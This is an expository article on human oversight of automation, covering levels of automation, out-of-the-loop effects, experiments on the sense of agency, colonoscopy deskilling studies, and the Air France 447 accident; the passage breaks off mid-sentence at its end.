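# Human oversight and operator initiative in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems

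## Delegated control, human initiative and the forms of control

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person watches, questions, corrects or stops a machine doing part of their work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, developed the subject around cockpits, chemical plants and control rooms well before they applied it to cars and software. People who hand over a task usually keep the authority to step in, but handing it over changes what they know, practise and pay attention to, so it may also change whether they step in.

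*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something a human used to do. A partially autonomous system does part of a task without human guidance, or all of it under certain conditions, and leaves the rest to a person. A person delegates a task by giving a system the authority to do it on their behalf. The operator works with the system or supervises it while it runs. The overseer, who is often but not always the operator, is responsible for watching, checking, correcting or stopping it. Initiative means starting an action, a question or an objection without a prompt. For example, a pilot takes the initiative by asking why the fuel figure looks odd when no alarm has sounded, but not by answering an alarm.

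Designers have a practical reason to keep a person involved. According to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, no designer can foresee everything that may happen in a complex environment, and people must use their experience and judgement to handle the rest.

### Supervisory control and the ten levels

A pilot flying by hand corrects the bank of the wings from moment to moment. When the pilot instead turns a knob to a new heading and lets the autopilot fly the turn, the machine runs the fast cycle of sensing and correcting, while the pilot sets goals now and then and watches the results. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called this arrangement supervisory control.

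Much of the early work concerned machines on the seabed, where muddy water hid the task from the operator and signals came back late. In the late 1970s a laboratory at MIT built a manipulator arm that an operator could teach to take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the gripper on the nut, recorded the position and entered a short program to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the pull met resistance, the nut was still on, so the arm let go, turned back and began again. The operator could interrupt at any point by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. Even this small system had trouble with the handover, because the stick and the arm were in different positions when the operator interrupted, and their positions had to match again before work could continue.

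How much should the machine do? Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, answered with a scale of ten levels, which later authors shortened and reworded. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), a study of air traffic controllers, reproduce a condensed version. In it the machine

1. offers no help, and the person does everything;
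2. offers a full set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time for a veto, then acts;
7. acts, and always informs the person afterwards;
8. acts, and informs the person only on request;
9. acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person;
10. decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

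A change of heading shows how levels 4 to 7 differ. An airliner is flying due east, on a heading of 090 degrees, towards a thunderstorm, and its computer works out that a turn to 120 will avoid the storm. At level 4 the computer displays the figure 120, and the aircraft turns only when the pilot dials it in. At level 5 a button appears beside the figure, and the aircraft turns if the pilot presses it. At level 6 the display shows that the turn will begin in fifteen seconds unless the pilot cancels it. At level 7 the aircraft starts to turn before the pilot is told, so the pilot can only undo a turn that has already begun. The step from 4 to 5 saves the pilot a little dialling. The step from 5 to 6 is much larger than it looks on the list, because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the pilot is too busy to respond, the aircraft stays on 090 at level 5 but turns to 120 at level 6.

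A single ladder cannot properly describe a task in which a machine does one part entirely and another not at all. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four functions that can each have their own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the storm example, the radar may gather echoes with no human help and a computer may project where the storm is going, while the pilot chooses the new heading and flies the turn by hand. It would be misleading to call that aircraft either "highly automated" or "manually flown".

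Separating the functions matters for safety rules because most of the argument is about the third one. The FAA advises designers that automation should do no more than suggest a preferred choice (level 4) when uncertainty and risk are high. It also advises that automation should not veto a user's action without a means of override, except when the user has too little time to decide. This exception is considerable because dangerous situations are often short.

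### Consent and exception

The reversal between levels 5 and 6 separates two ways of running a delegated task. Under management by consent, the system acts only after a person approves. In an early cockpit example, the Airbus A320's flight management system does not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the system acts unless a person intervenes. Level 6 is the clearest case, but higher levels also qualify as long as the person can still interrupt or reverse the action.

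Management by exception is older than computers. Dekker and Woods trace it to the factory reformers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, including Frederick Taylor, who recommended in 1911 that managers receive only condensed reports, with anything unusually good or bad already pointed out by an assistant. In the 1970s engineers gave the assistant's job to a computer. The method is attractive because it lets one person supervise far more than they could control. Air traffic planners in the 1990s hoped to use it to let aircraft choose their own routes and keep their own distance, with controllers stepping in only where that failed.

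To see what this would demand of a controller, Dekker and Woods briefed working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers on the proposed rules and gave them simulated incidents to resolve together, such as a communications failure or a loss of cabin pressure. If the controllers intervened early, they had little evidence to justify taking back authority, and they slowed the traffic and added to their own work. If they waited, they took over in the middle of a worsening situation. Even if a computer flags exceptions, somebody has to set the threshold in advance, and that threshold is typically reached too early or too late. Because the system did not yet exist, these results show what kind of difficulty to expect but not how often it would occur. Still, the participants were experienced and the problems realistic, and the difficulty seems to follow from the arrangement itself.

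Part of the trouble is that "exception" can mean either an anomaly or a situation that calls for intervention. A computer can detect from their positions that two aircraft are on converging courses. Whether a controller should intervene depends on whether the two crews have noticed and are dealing with it, which is a judgement about other agents. Dekker and Woods point out that the ten levels describe how far a supervisor may intervene but not how a supervisor would know when to do so. They cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants. Supervisors there had the authority to act, but they could see little of the process and did not know how a manual correction would interact with the automatic one, so they often let the anomaly grow.

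Consent avoids this problem because the system must wait for approval. But the requests interrupt the operator, and a person who approves many requests of the same kind may start approving them without looking.

### What automation leaves to the operator

Both arrangements assume that the person in reserve can do the job when needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument for doubting this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is chiefly about process plants but takes some examples from the flight deck. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving them whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones. The operator now has to check that the automatic system is working and, if it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

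Automation removes the practice that operators need to take over control well. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots, overcorrects and makes the process oscillate around its target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a novice. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, when unusual actions are needed and the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average.

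Knowledge also fades when operators don't use it often. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also need to know what the plant is doing now. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act on an alarm at once has no time to do this. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

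Vigilance experiments since 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm must therefore do the monitoring, and somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Managers had tried making operators keep a written log, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

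The paper is a short review with no experiment of its own, and its claims are not equally well supported. Decades of laboratory work supported the limit on vigilance. The loss of inherited skill was only a concern in 1983, and later researchers looked for it directly using flight simulators and hospital records. Operators also do not always grow passive. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

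The paper suggests that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is not possible, although a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. It also recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault also hides it until the fault is beyond control. When failures develop within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The most successful systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

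Two later terms cover much of the same subject and are easy to confuse. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have only watched a system become less able to notice trouble and take over. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. A person showing automation bias may still have the abilities that the out-of-the-loop problem weakens, but fail to use them. The FAA distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces. A pilot makes an error of omission by missing a thunderstorm because the computer missed it, and an error of commission by accepting the computer's recommendation to turn into a storm that is in plain view. The agency expects early training to reduce errors of commission among newcomers, but is less hopeful about errors of omission or about experts.

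### Wiener's argument from speed

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that even a skilled, rested and attentive operator may not be enough to keep a machine under control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected the view that a machine must remain subject to its makers because they made it. Game-playing programs were already a counterexample, since one that learned draughts could beat the person who had written it after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

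The argument applies even if the machine is not clever. A machine that works much faster than people can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. People can still criticize its work in theory, but their criticism is useless because it comes after the damage. Wiener compared this to a driver who sees a wall but brakes only when the car has already reached it.

A person with the power to stop a machine must also know when to use it. Wiener compared this problem to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they no longer sense the muscles' position. An operator with a working switch but no timely information is in a similar position. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Although nothing in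 the factory happens in a fraction of a second, the owner is ruined because bottles pile up faster than news of them arrives.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently once a machine has started, they must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A factory could halt when its warehouse is full, and then a slow owner would do no harm. This narrows Wiener's argument but does not refute it, because somebody still has to think of the full warehouse in advance, which means that people exercise control when they design the system instead of when it acts.

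### Four forms of control

Giving an order in the moment is therefore only one way to control something. Wiener saw that a machine might also influence its owner. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that the two do not go together, and that a clever Greek slave must often have directed the actions of a less intelligent Roman master. The slave would almost certainly have done this without giving orders.

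Herbert Simon, in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises, some factual (the bridge is closed) and others about goals (arrive early, spend little). An organisation need not dictate the conclusion if it can supply enough of the premises, through training, reports and targets, and let its members reason from them. Charles Perrow, in *Complex Organizations*, sorted controls by how noticeable they are. Orders, direct surveillance and rules are obtrusive, while standard procedures and specialised jobs are less so. Control of premises is wholly unobtrusive, because the people under it limit of their own accord what they attend to and which alternatives they consider.

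Applying these ideas to people and machines gives four forms of control. An explicit command is an instruction that the receiver can recognise as one. A standing rule applies to every case of a certain kind until somebody changes it. Built-in design makes some actions possible or easy and others impossible. Control of premises steers a decision through the information, options or goals it starts from. A driver and a navigation app can control each other in all four ways.

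| Form of control | From person to machine | From machine to person |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | The driver enters an address. | The app announces a left turn. |
| Standing rule | The driver chooses "avoid tolls" once, and the setting governs every later trip. | A delivery firm's app requires a reason whenever a driver leaves the route. |
| Built-in design | The makers give the app no connection to the steering, so it cannot turn the car. | The app locks its keyboard while the car is moving, so the driver cannot type a new destination. |
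| Control of premises | Someone reports an accident, real or invented, and the app sends traffic another way. | The app shows three routes with arrival times and leaves a fourth off the screen. |

The forms of control differ in how easily a person can refuse them. A driver who hears "turn left" can drive straight on, and knows that he or she has done so. An operator cannot refuse a locked keyboard, but the lock is obvious. When a navigation app shows three routes and leaves out a fourth, the driver has nothing to refuse. The driver still makes a real choice, but only among the routes the app shows.

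A machine can therefore have a good deal of control even in the lower half of the ten-level scale. At level 3 the machine only narrows the options and the person decides, but a pilot who sees headings of 120 and 135 on the display, and never sees 060, may leave the storm on the side the computer selected. Taylor's assistant had similar control because he chose what the manager would read. Control of premises is not improper in itself. All advice supplies premises, and an army depends on them in mission command, where a commander states the aim and leaves the method to subordinates. Whether such control is proper depends on whether the person can get at other premises. The FAA recommends that displays make automated and non-automated information equally prominent, so that users can look for evidence against the machine's suggestion before they act on it.

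Four questions show how any such arrangement divides control between people and machines: who starts an action, who can stop it, what the overseer sees, and how much time there is. For the airliner at level 6, the computer starts the turn and the pilot can stop it. The pilot sees the heading and a countdown, but perhaps not the radar picture used to choose the heading. Fifteen seconds is ample for pressing a button, but probably too short for judging whether 120 is the right heading if the pilot has not been following the weather.

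## Flight-simulator and colonoscopy studies of what delegation does to operators

Since Bainbridge, researchers have tried to establish whether people who monitor a machine instead of doing the work themselves lose the feeling of being in control, the readiness to notice trouble and take over, or the skill itself. A pilot who feels like a passenger might still fly well when the autopilot quits, while one who feels fully in charge might be slow to notice the failure. Researchers study the feeling of control with ratings and time estimates, and readiness by making automation fail. The best-known recent evidence on skill comes from hospital records.

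### The feeling of control

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's actions and, through them, their effects. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people to rate how much control they felt, on a scale such as 1 to 7. In *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out that these ratings can be unreliable because people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt the same in all of them.

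Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. In the original procedure, a participant watches a clock hand that turns once in about two and a half seconds, presses a key when they choose, and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later. The participant then reports where the hand was at the press or at the tone. People report the press as later, and the tone as earlier, than when either occurs alone. If the press seems 20 milliseconds late and the tone 40 milliseconds early, the perceived gap shrinks from 250 milliseconds to 190. The effect disappears when the movement is involuntary, so psychologists treat it as a sign of agency. In a simpler version, participants only estimate how long the gap lasted, and a shorter estimate counts as more agency.

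Psychologists disagree about what binding measures. It rises and falls with people's ratings in some experiments but not in others. Wen and colleagues suggest that binding may reflect how a causal link alters the perception of time, while ratings also reflect expectation, inference and bias.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a simulated cockpit. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, watched their aircraft follow a planned route until another aircraft, ringed in red, appeared on it. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and engaging it with a button. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and the participant estimated the delay on a scale from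 zero to three seconds.

The computer detected the conflict in all four conditions, but its share of the other three steps varied. In the first condition, the participant chose a heading, set it and engaged it. In the second, the computer displayed a heading, and the participant set and engaged it. In the third, the computer also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button to engage it. In the fourth, the computer did everything and the participant watched. The second condition matches level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the pilot dials in a suggested heading of 120, and the third matches level 5, where the pilot presses a button beside the number.

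Each participant completed nine trials per condition and then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The estimated delays grew longer and the ratings fell with each increase in automation. The two measures had an average correlation of −0.84 within individuals.

The first three conditions are the most informative to compare because participants judged the same interval in each, from their own button press to the message, and only the events before the press differed. Choosing and setting the heading therefore seems to contribute to the feeling that the press did something. This is awkward for management by consent, because an operator who only approves has full power to refuse but feels less like the cause of the result than one who sets the same heading by hand. People who answer a software agent's permission prompts are in much the same position.

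The experiment was small, though, with each participant giving three estimates for each combination of delay and automation. Participants also gave only one rating per condition, knowing which condition it was. A correlation across four points is also high whenever both measures rise or fall steadily across the conditions. In the fully automatic condition there was no press to judge from, so participants estimated the time from a light and a sound instead. Automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, although binding experiments normally use shorter delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that each task has its own range of delays in which binding occurs, which is possible, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

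### Whether the feeling falls steadily

Experiments on continuous control have produced a different curve. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked 60 people to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar with a joystick. They were not told that the computer hid the true cursor and displayed a corrected one. At 90% automation, a participant whose joystick put the cursor 100 pixels off centre saw it only 10 pixels off. Participants rated their control higher at 33% automation than with no automation, and the ratings then levelled off. They fell below the unaided ratings only at 95% and at full automation, where the joystick had no effect.

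People apparently take credit for a good result if they were doing something at the time. In an earlier experiment that Ueda and colleagues describe, participants used two keys to steer a dot into a square, and the computer kept the dot from moving away from the square. Participants felt more in control with this help than when the dot followed every key press, including the wrong ones.

The two curves are less contradictory than they look because the studies used "level of automation" differently. Berberian and colleagues openly automated whole steps of the task, while Ueda and colleagues kept the participant's hand moving throughout and secretly removed a share of the error. Driving assistance can resemble either arrangement. When a car corrects the steering, its motion seldom matches exactly what the driver's hands would have produced, so Wen and colleagues propose that the feeling of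 control may depend on whether the car goes where the driver intends. They base this hypothesis on laboratory work and do not report testing it on the road.

Invisible help cannot be the whole explanation of the difference, since people in other experiments felt more control even after being told about the assistance. But visible disagreement seems to matter. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm towards an object with a joystick. The arm's direction was a weighted mixture:

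direction of arm = α × robot's direction + (1 − α) × person's direction

At α = 0 the person steers alone, and at α = 1 the robot does. Suppose the person pushes straight ahead while the robot's shortest path lies directly to the left. At α = 0.5 the arm moves 45 degrees to the left of the person's command, and at α = 0.75 about 72 degrees. The joystick still controlled the speed, and the arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, so participants could always stop the arm.

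Ratings of agency fell as α rose, mostly in the middle of the range, while the arm's path became shorter and more efficient (the correlation between agency and path length was 0.52). In the cursor experiment, agency and performance had at first improved together. One likely reason for the difference is that people can see a robot arm turn away from their push, whereas the corrected cursor looked like good tracking. Collier and colleagues propose using the angle between the person's command and the arm's movement as a running estimate of lost agency.

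Collier and colleagues also gave participants a dial for α that they could turn at any time. In two-thirds of 192 trials the setting never changed during the trial, and in just over half it averaged close to the starting value of 0.5. They acknowledge that the starting value may have biased people, and that turning a dial while steering takes effort. Although participants always had authority over how much the robot did, whoever chose the starting value may have had as much influence on it as they did.

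### Whether reliable assistance strengthens the feeling

Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, found that people had a stronger sense of control with a less reliable system. Participants saw a cloud of dots drifting left or right and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. On some trials they chose the key, and on others the computer chose and they had to comply. A tone followed each keypress, and participants estimated the delay between the two. Underestimating this delay, an effect called binding, is taken as a sign of feeling in control. Participants underestimated it by an average of 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 127 with the most reliable. The difference appeared only on trials in which the computer displayed its confidence, where the figures were 184 and 121.

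Vantrepotte and colleagues propose that people put more effort into a task when their assistant is unreliable, that seeing the assistant's confidence helps them judge how much effort to make, and that effort strengthens agency. Another result fits badly with the cockpit experiment. When the computer did not display its confidence, binding was stronger when it dictated the choice than when participants chose freely. Participants also rated the reliable system as the most useful and satisfying. If binding follows effort, as the researchers suggest, it is a doubtful measure of how much control people feel they have.

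*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) measured agency with ratings instead and found the opposite result for reliability. Participants inflated a simulated balloon for money. Each pump added to their winnings, but they lost them all if the balloon burst. In one experiment the pumping was always automatic and participants could stop it at any time, so the conditions differed only in how it began. The average agency rating was 5.1 out of 7 when participants chose which key to press and when, and 3.8 when the computer started by itself. In another experiment a warning flashed on 20%, 50% or 80% of trials. As the warning became more reliable, agency ratings rose from 3.5 to 3.9, and the number of pumps on balloons that did not burst rose from about 32 to 37.

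Chen and Zhang attribute the conflict with Vantrepotte and colleagues to the type of error. Their own system missed dangers, while the earlier one, they write, raised false alarms. This doesn't describe the earlier task very well, because a computer that chooses left when the correct answer is right has made a wrong choice, which is neither a miss nor a false alarm in the usual sense. The difference in measures is a simpler explanation, since one team collected ratings and the other collected time estimates, and the two are known to diverge.

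Chen and Zhang's experiments also do not establish their claim that people took fewer risks with automation because they felt less in control. People chose fewer pumps when a computer did the pumping (14.8, against 17.0 by hand), but the experiments did not vary the feeling of control separately from the automation. In the warning experiment, the warning came when the balloon was about half full. A player who had learned this could safely pump almost as many times again, so extra pumps after a warning may have been a sensible use of information.

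### Readiness to take over

Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, propose that a weaker sense of agency contributes to the out-of-the-loop problem. They cite evidence that people monitor events more closely when they control them. The proposal is plausible, but the direct evidence on readiness comes from older experiments in which the automation failed and the researchers recorded what people did next.

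In Endsley and Kiris (1995), *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. After the system failed, they had to make the decisions themselves. Those with poorer situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what was going on and what it implied, took longer to decide. How much situation awareness participants lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

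Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including poor vigilance, excessive trust and changes in the feedback operators receive. They concluded that the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who has to choose a route must compare the alternatives and so learns what they are, while someone watching a program choose can see the same information without working out what follows from it. If this is right, a better display will not fully solve the problem, because all the information may already be on the screen.

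*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) examined an earlier stage, whether operators notice the failure at all. Participants flew a simple flight simulation, tracking a target by hand and managing fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

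After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching its failures than people with the changing one. A separate group that only had to monitor the routine caught failures efficiently whatever its reliability, so the missed failures were not too hard to see. Busy participants had apparently stopped looking where nothing seemed to change, which is a reasonable way to divide attention until the routine misses something serious. The finding also qualifies the old result that vigilance fades when little happens, because here the loss depended on having other work to do and would not have appeared in a test of monitoring alone.

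Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to see how such costs change as machines do more. More automation clearly improved performance while everything worked and, to a lesser extent, reduced workload. It also worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. These losses were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the example of the airliner and the thunderstorm, this is the step from projecting where the storm is going to recommending a turn to 120.

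This agrees with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because a recommendation removes the need to work out what the information implies. It also gives some support to the FAA's particular caution about automated choices. But the boundary is a tendency across experiments with different tasks, so we can't assume every analytical aid is safe. An analysis can leave the operator with only one sensible option even when the computer recommends nothing.

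In a paper on requests for drivers to take back control, Schwarz cites data suggesting that after highly automated driving, people take about 15 seconds to get the car back under control and may need as many as 40 to drive it steadily. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but drivers still failed to prevent the car from hitting an object ahead. They seem not to have understood that they needed to take over.

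### Skill without the machine

These experiments last minutes or hours, so they cannot show whether people gradually forget how to do the work. Researchers can look for this in medicine, because hospitals record results both with and without a machine's help.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video. The doctor still starts every action and can ignore any mark, but the software takes over part of the visual search. The doctor can notice a spot the software missed only while the camera is passing it. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

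Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021. A trial at the centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still performed some procedures without it. The researchers counted only these unassisted procedures, over roughly three months on each side of the change, and left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

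Before the software was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with the software. Doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients analysed. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting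 the bowel. They add that the two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible factor.

In the study's second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the software on and 22.4% without it, both below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any software. In randomised trials, such software raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may overstate this benefit, because doctors in the unassisted groups may have become worse at finding adenomas on their own after using the software with other patients. But the 25.3% rate would also be explained if patients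 in the second period had fewer adenomas to find.

Even if the software did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the software made doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it was off. They cite an experiment on breast X-rays in which physicians detected less when they expected computer support. These would be losses of readiness rather than skill, closer to what Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh observed, and they might be quicker to reverse.

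In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who has reliable help in spotting polyps practises that part less and may give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The recommendation resembles Bainbridge's short periods of manual control. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors redirected their attention. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and they call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

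### Later colonoscopy studies

Two later publications did not find this decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years, where half of the examination rooms had the software. They matched similar patients and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. Detection without the software did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved.

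A letter in response, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports a different pattern in the same data. Doctors working without the software found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the harm occurs while the software is on, and a study of unassisted performance would not detect it. Doctors did not choose their room and the groups were well matched, but chance differences in who had cancer are hard to rule out in one centre, even with the low probabilities the letter reports.

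The closest follow-up to the Polish study is Norwegian, and Yuichi Mori worked on both. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) observed 13 doctors across 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the percentage of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

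| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly from the first phase to the third, so there was no sign of a lasting gain or loss in skill.

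This weakens the case for rapid deskilling but does not refute the Polish finding. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The five-millimetre threshold excludes the smallest growths, which are mostly what the software helps to find and might be the first that a less attentive doctor would miss. Polish doctors also alternated between days with and without the software, while Norwegian doctors lost it altogether and may have resumed their old habits. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

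### Feeling and ability

The colonoscopy records can show that results changed, but it is hard to tell from them whether the change came from skill, attention, workload or the mix of patients. Experiments with failing automation are better at identifying the cause because the researcher controls the machine, but they show only that people respond poorly soon after watching it. The agency experiments do not test unaided ability.

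The cursor experiment gives the clearest reason not to judge people's ability by how much in control they feel. As the computer corrected more of the error, the hidden cursor, which followed the participant's actual joystick movements, strayed further from the target. Yet at 90% automation people felt as much in control as when they tracked the target alone. In the robot arm study, the feeling of control fell while results improved. A pilot's reported sense of control may therefore not show how well the pilot can fly. Berberian and colleagues left open whether a stronger sense of agency goes with better performance. To answer that for delegated work, researchers would have to record the sense of agency, make the automation fail and then test unaided skill in the same people, and none of these studies did all three.

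## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots have delegated much of their work to machines, and flight recorders show what happened when this failed. On Air France flight 447, in 2009, the automation returned control to the pilots without warning or explanation. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, pilots were flying by hand while a system that Boeing had left out of their manual kept pushing the nose down. Laboratory experiments had already found that people who have been monitoring a machine are slow to take over from it and perform badly when they do. In these accidents, the pilots also had to work out what the aircraft was doing before they could decide how to respond.

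### The loss of flight 447

Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. Searchers took 23 months to recover its recorders from the Atlantic seabed. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, then reconstructed the flight's last minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain left the cockpit for a scheduled rest at about 02:00 UTC. Of the two copilots who remained, the one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the one monitoring him had 6,547. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, in cloud and slight turbulence.

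An airliner calculates its speed using Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. If ice crystals block a tube, the measured pressure drops and so does the calculated speed, even though the aircraft has not slowed down. In one BEA example, a true speed of 272 knots appears as 97. The displayed altitude also drops by about 300 feet, because the computers use the speed to correct it. The A330 takes three speed measurements so that the computers can reject one that disagrees with the other two, but this does not help when ice blocks several probes at once.

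That is probably what happened at 2:10:05. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the flight-control computers switched to a different control law. On an A330, the control law determines how the computers turn electrical signals from the pilots' sticks into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. Because the measured speeds disagreed, the computers switched to a version of alternate law without that protection. The stick also now controlled roll more directly than the pilots were used to.

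A wing's lift increases with its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, up to a limit. Beyond that limit the wing stalls, meaning the air no longer flows smoothly over it and lift falls. In cruise at that height, an increase of only about 1.5 degrees sets off the stall warning.

The aircraft rolled to the right. The pilot flying announced that he had the controls, corrected the roll with large movements from side to side, and pulled the nose up. He may have been trying to regain 300 feet that his display wrongly showed the aircraft had lost. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute and losing speed. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

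Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling back on the sidestick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. Over about a minute, the horizontal tail moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in response to the pilot's inputs and stayed there.

By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at some 10,000 feet per minute. The copilots told him that they had lost control and did not understand why. None of the three ever identified the stall, and everyone on board died when the aircraft hit the sea. When the recording ended at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft was moving across the sea at 107 knots and falling at almost the same speed, with its nose still 16 degrees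 above the horizon.

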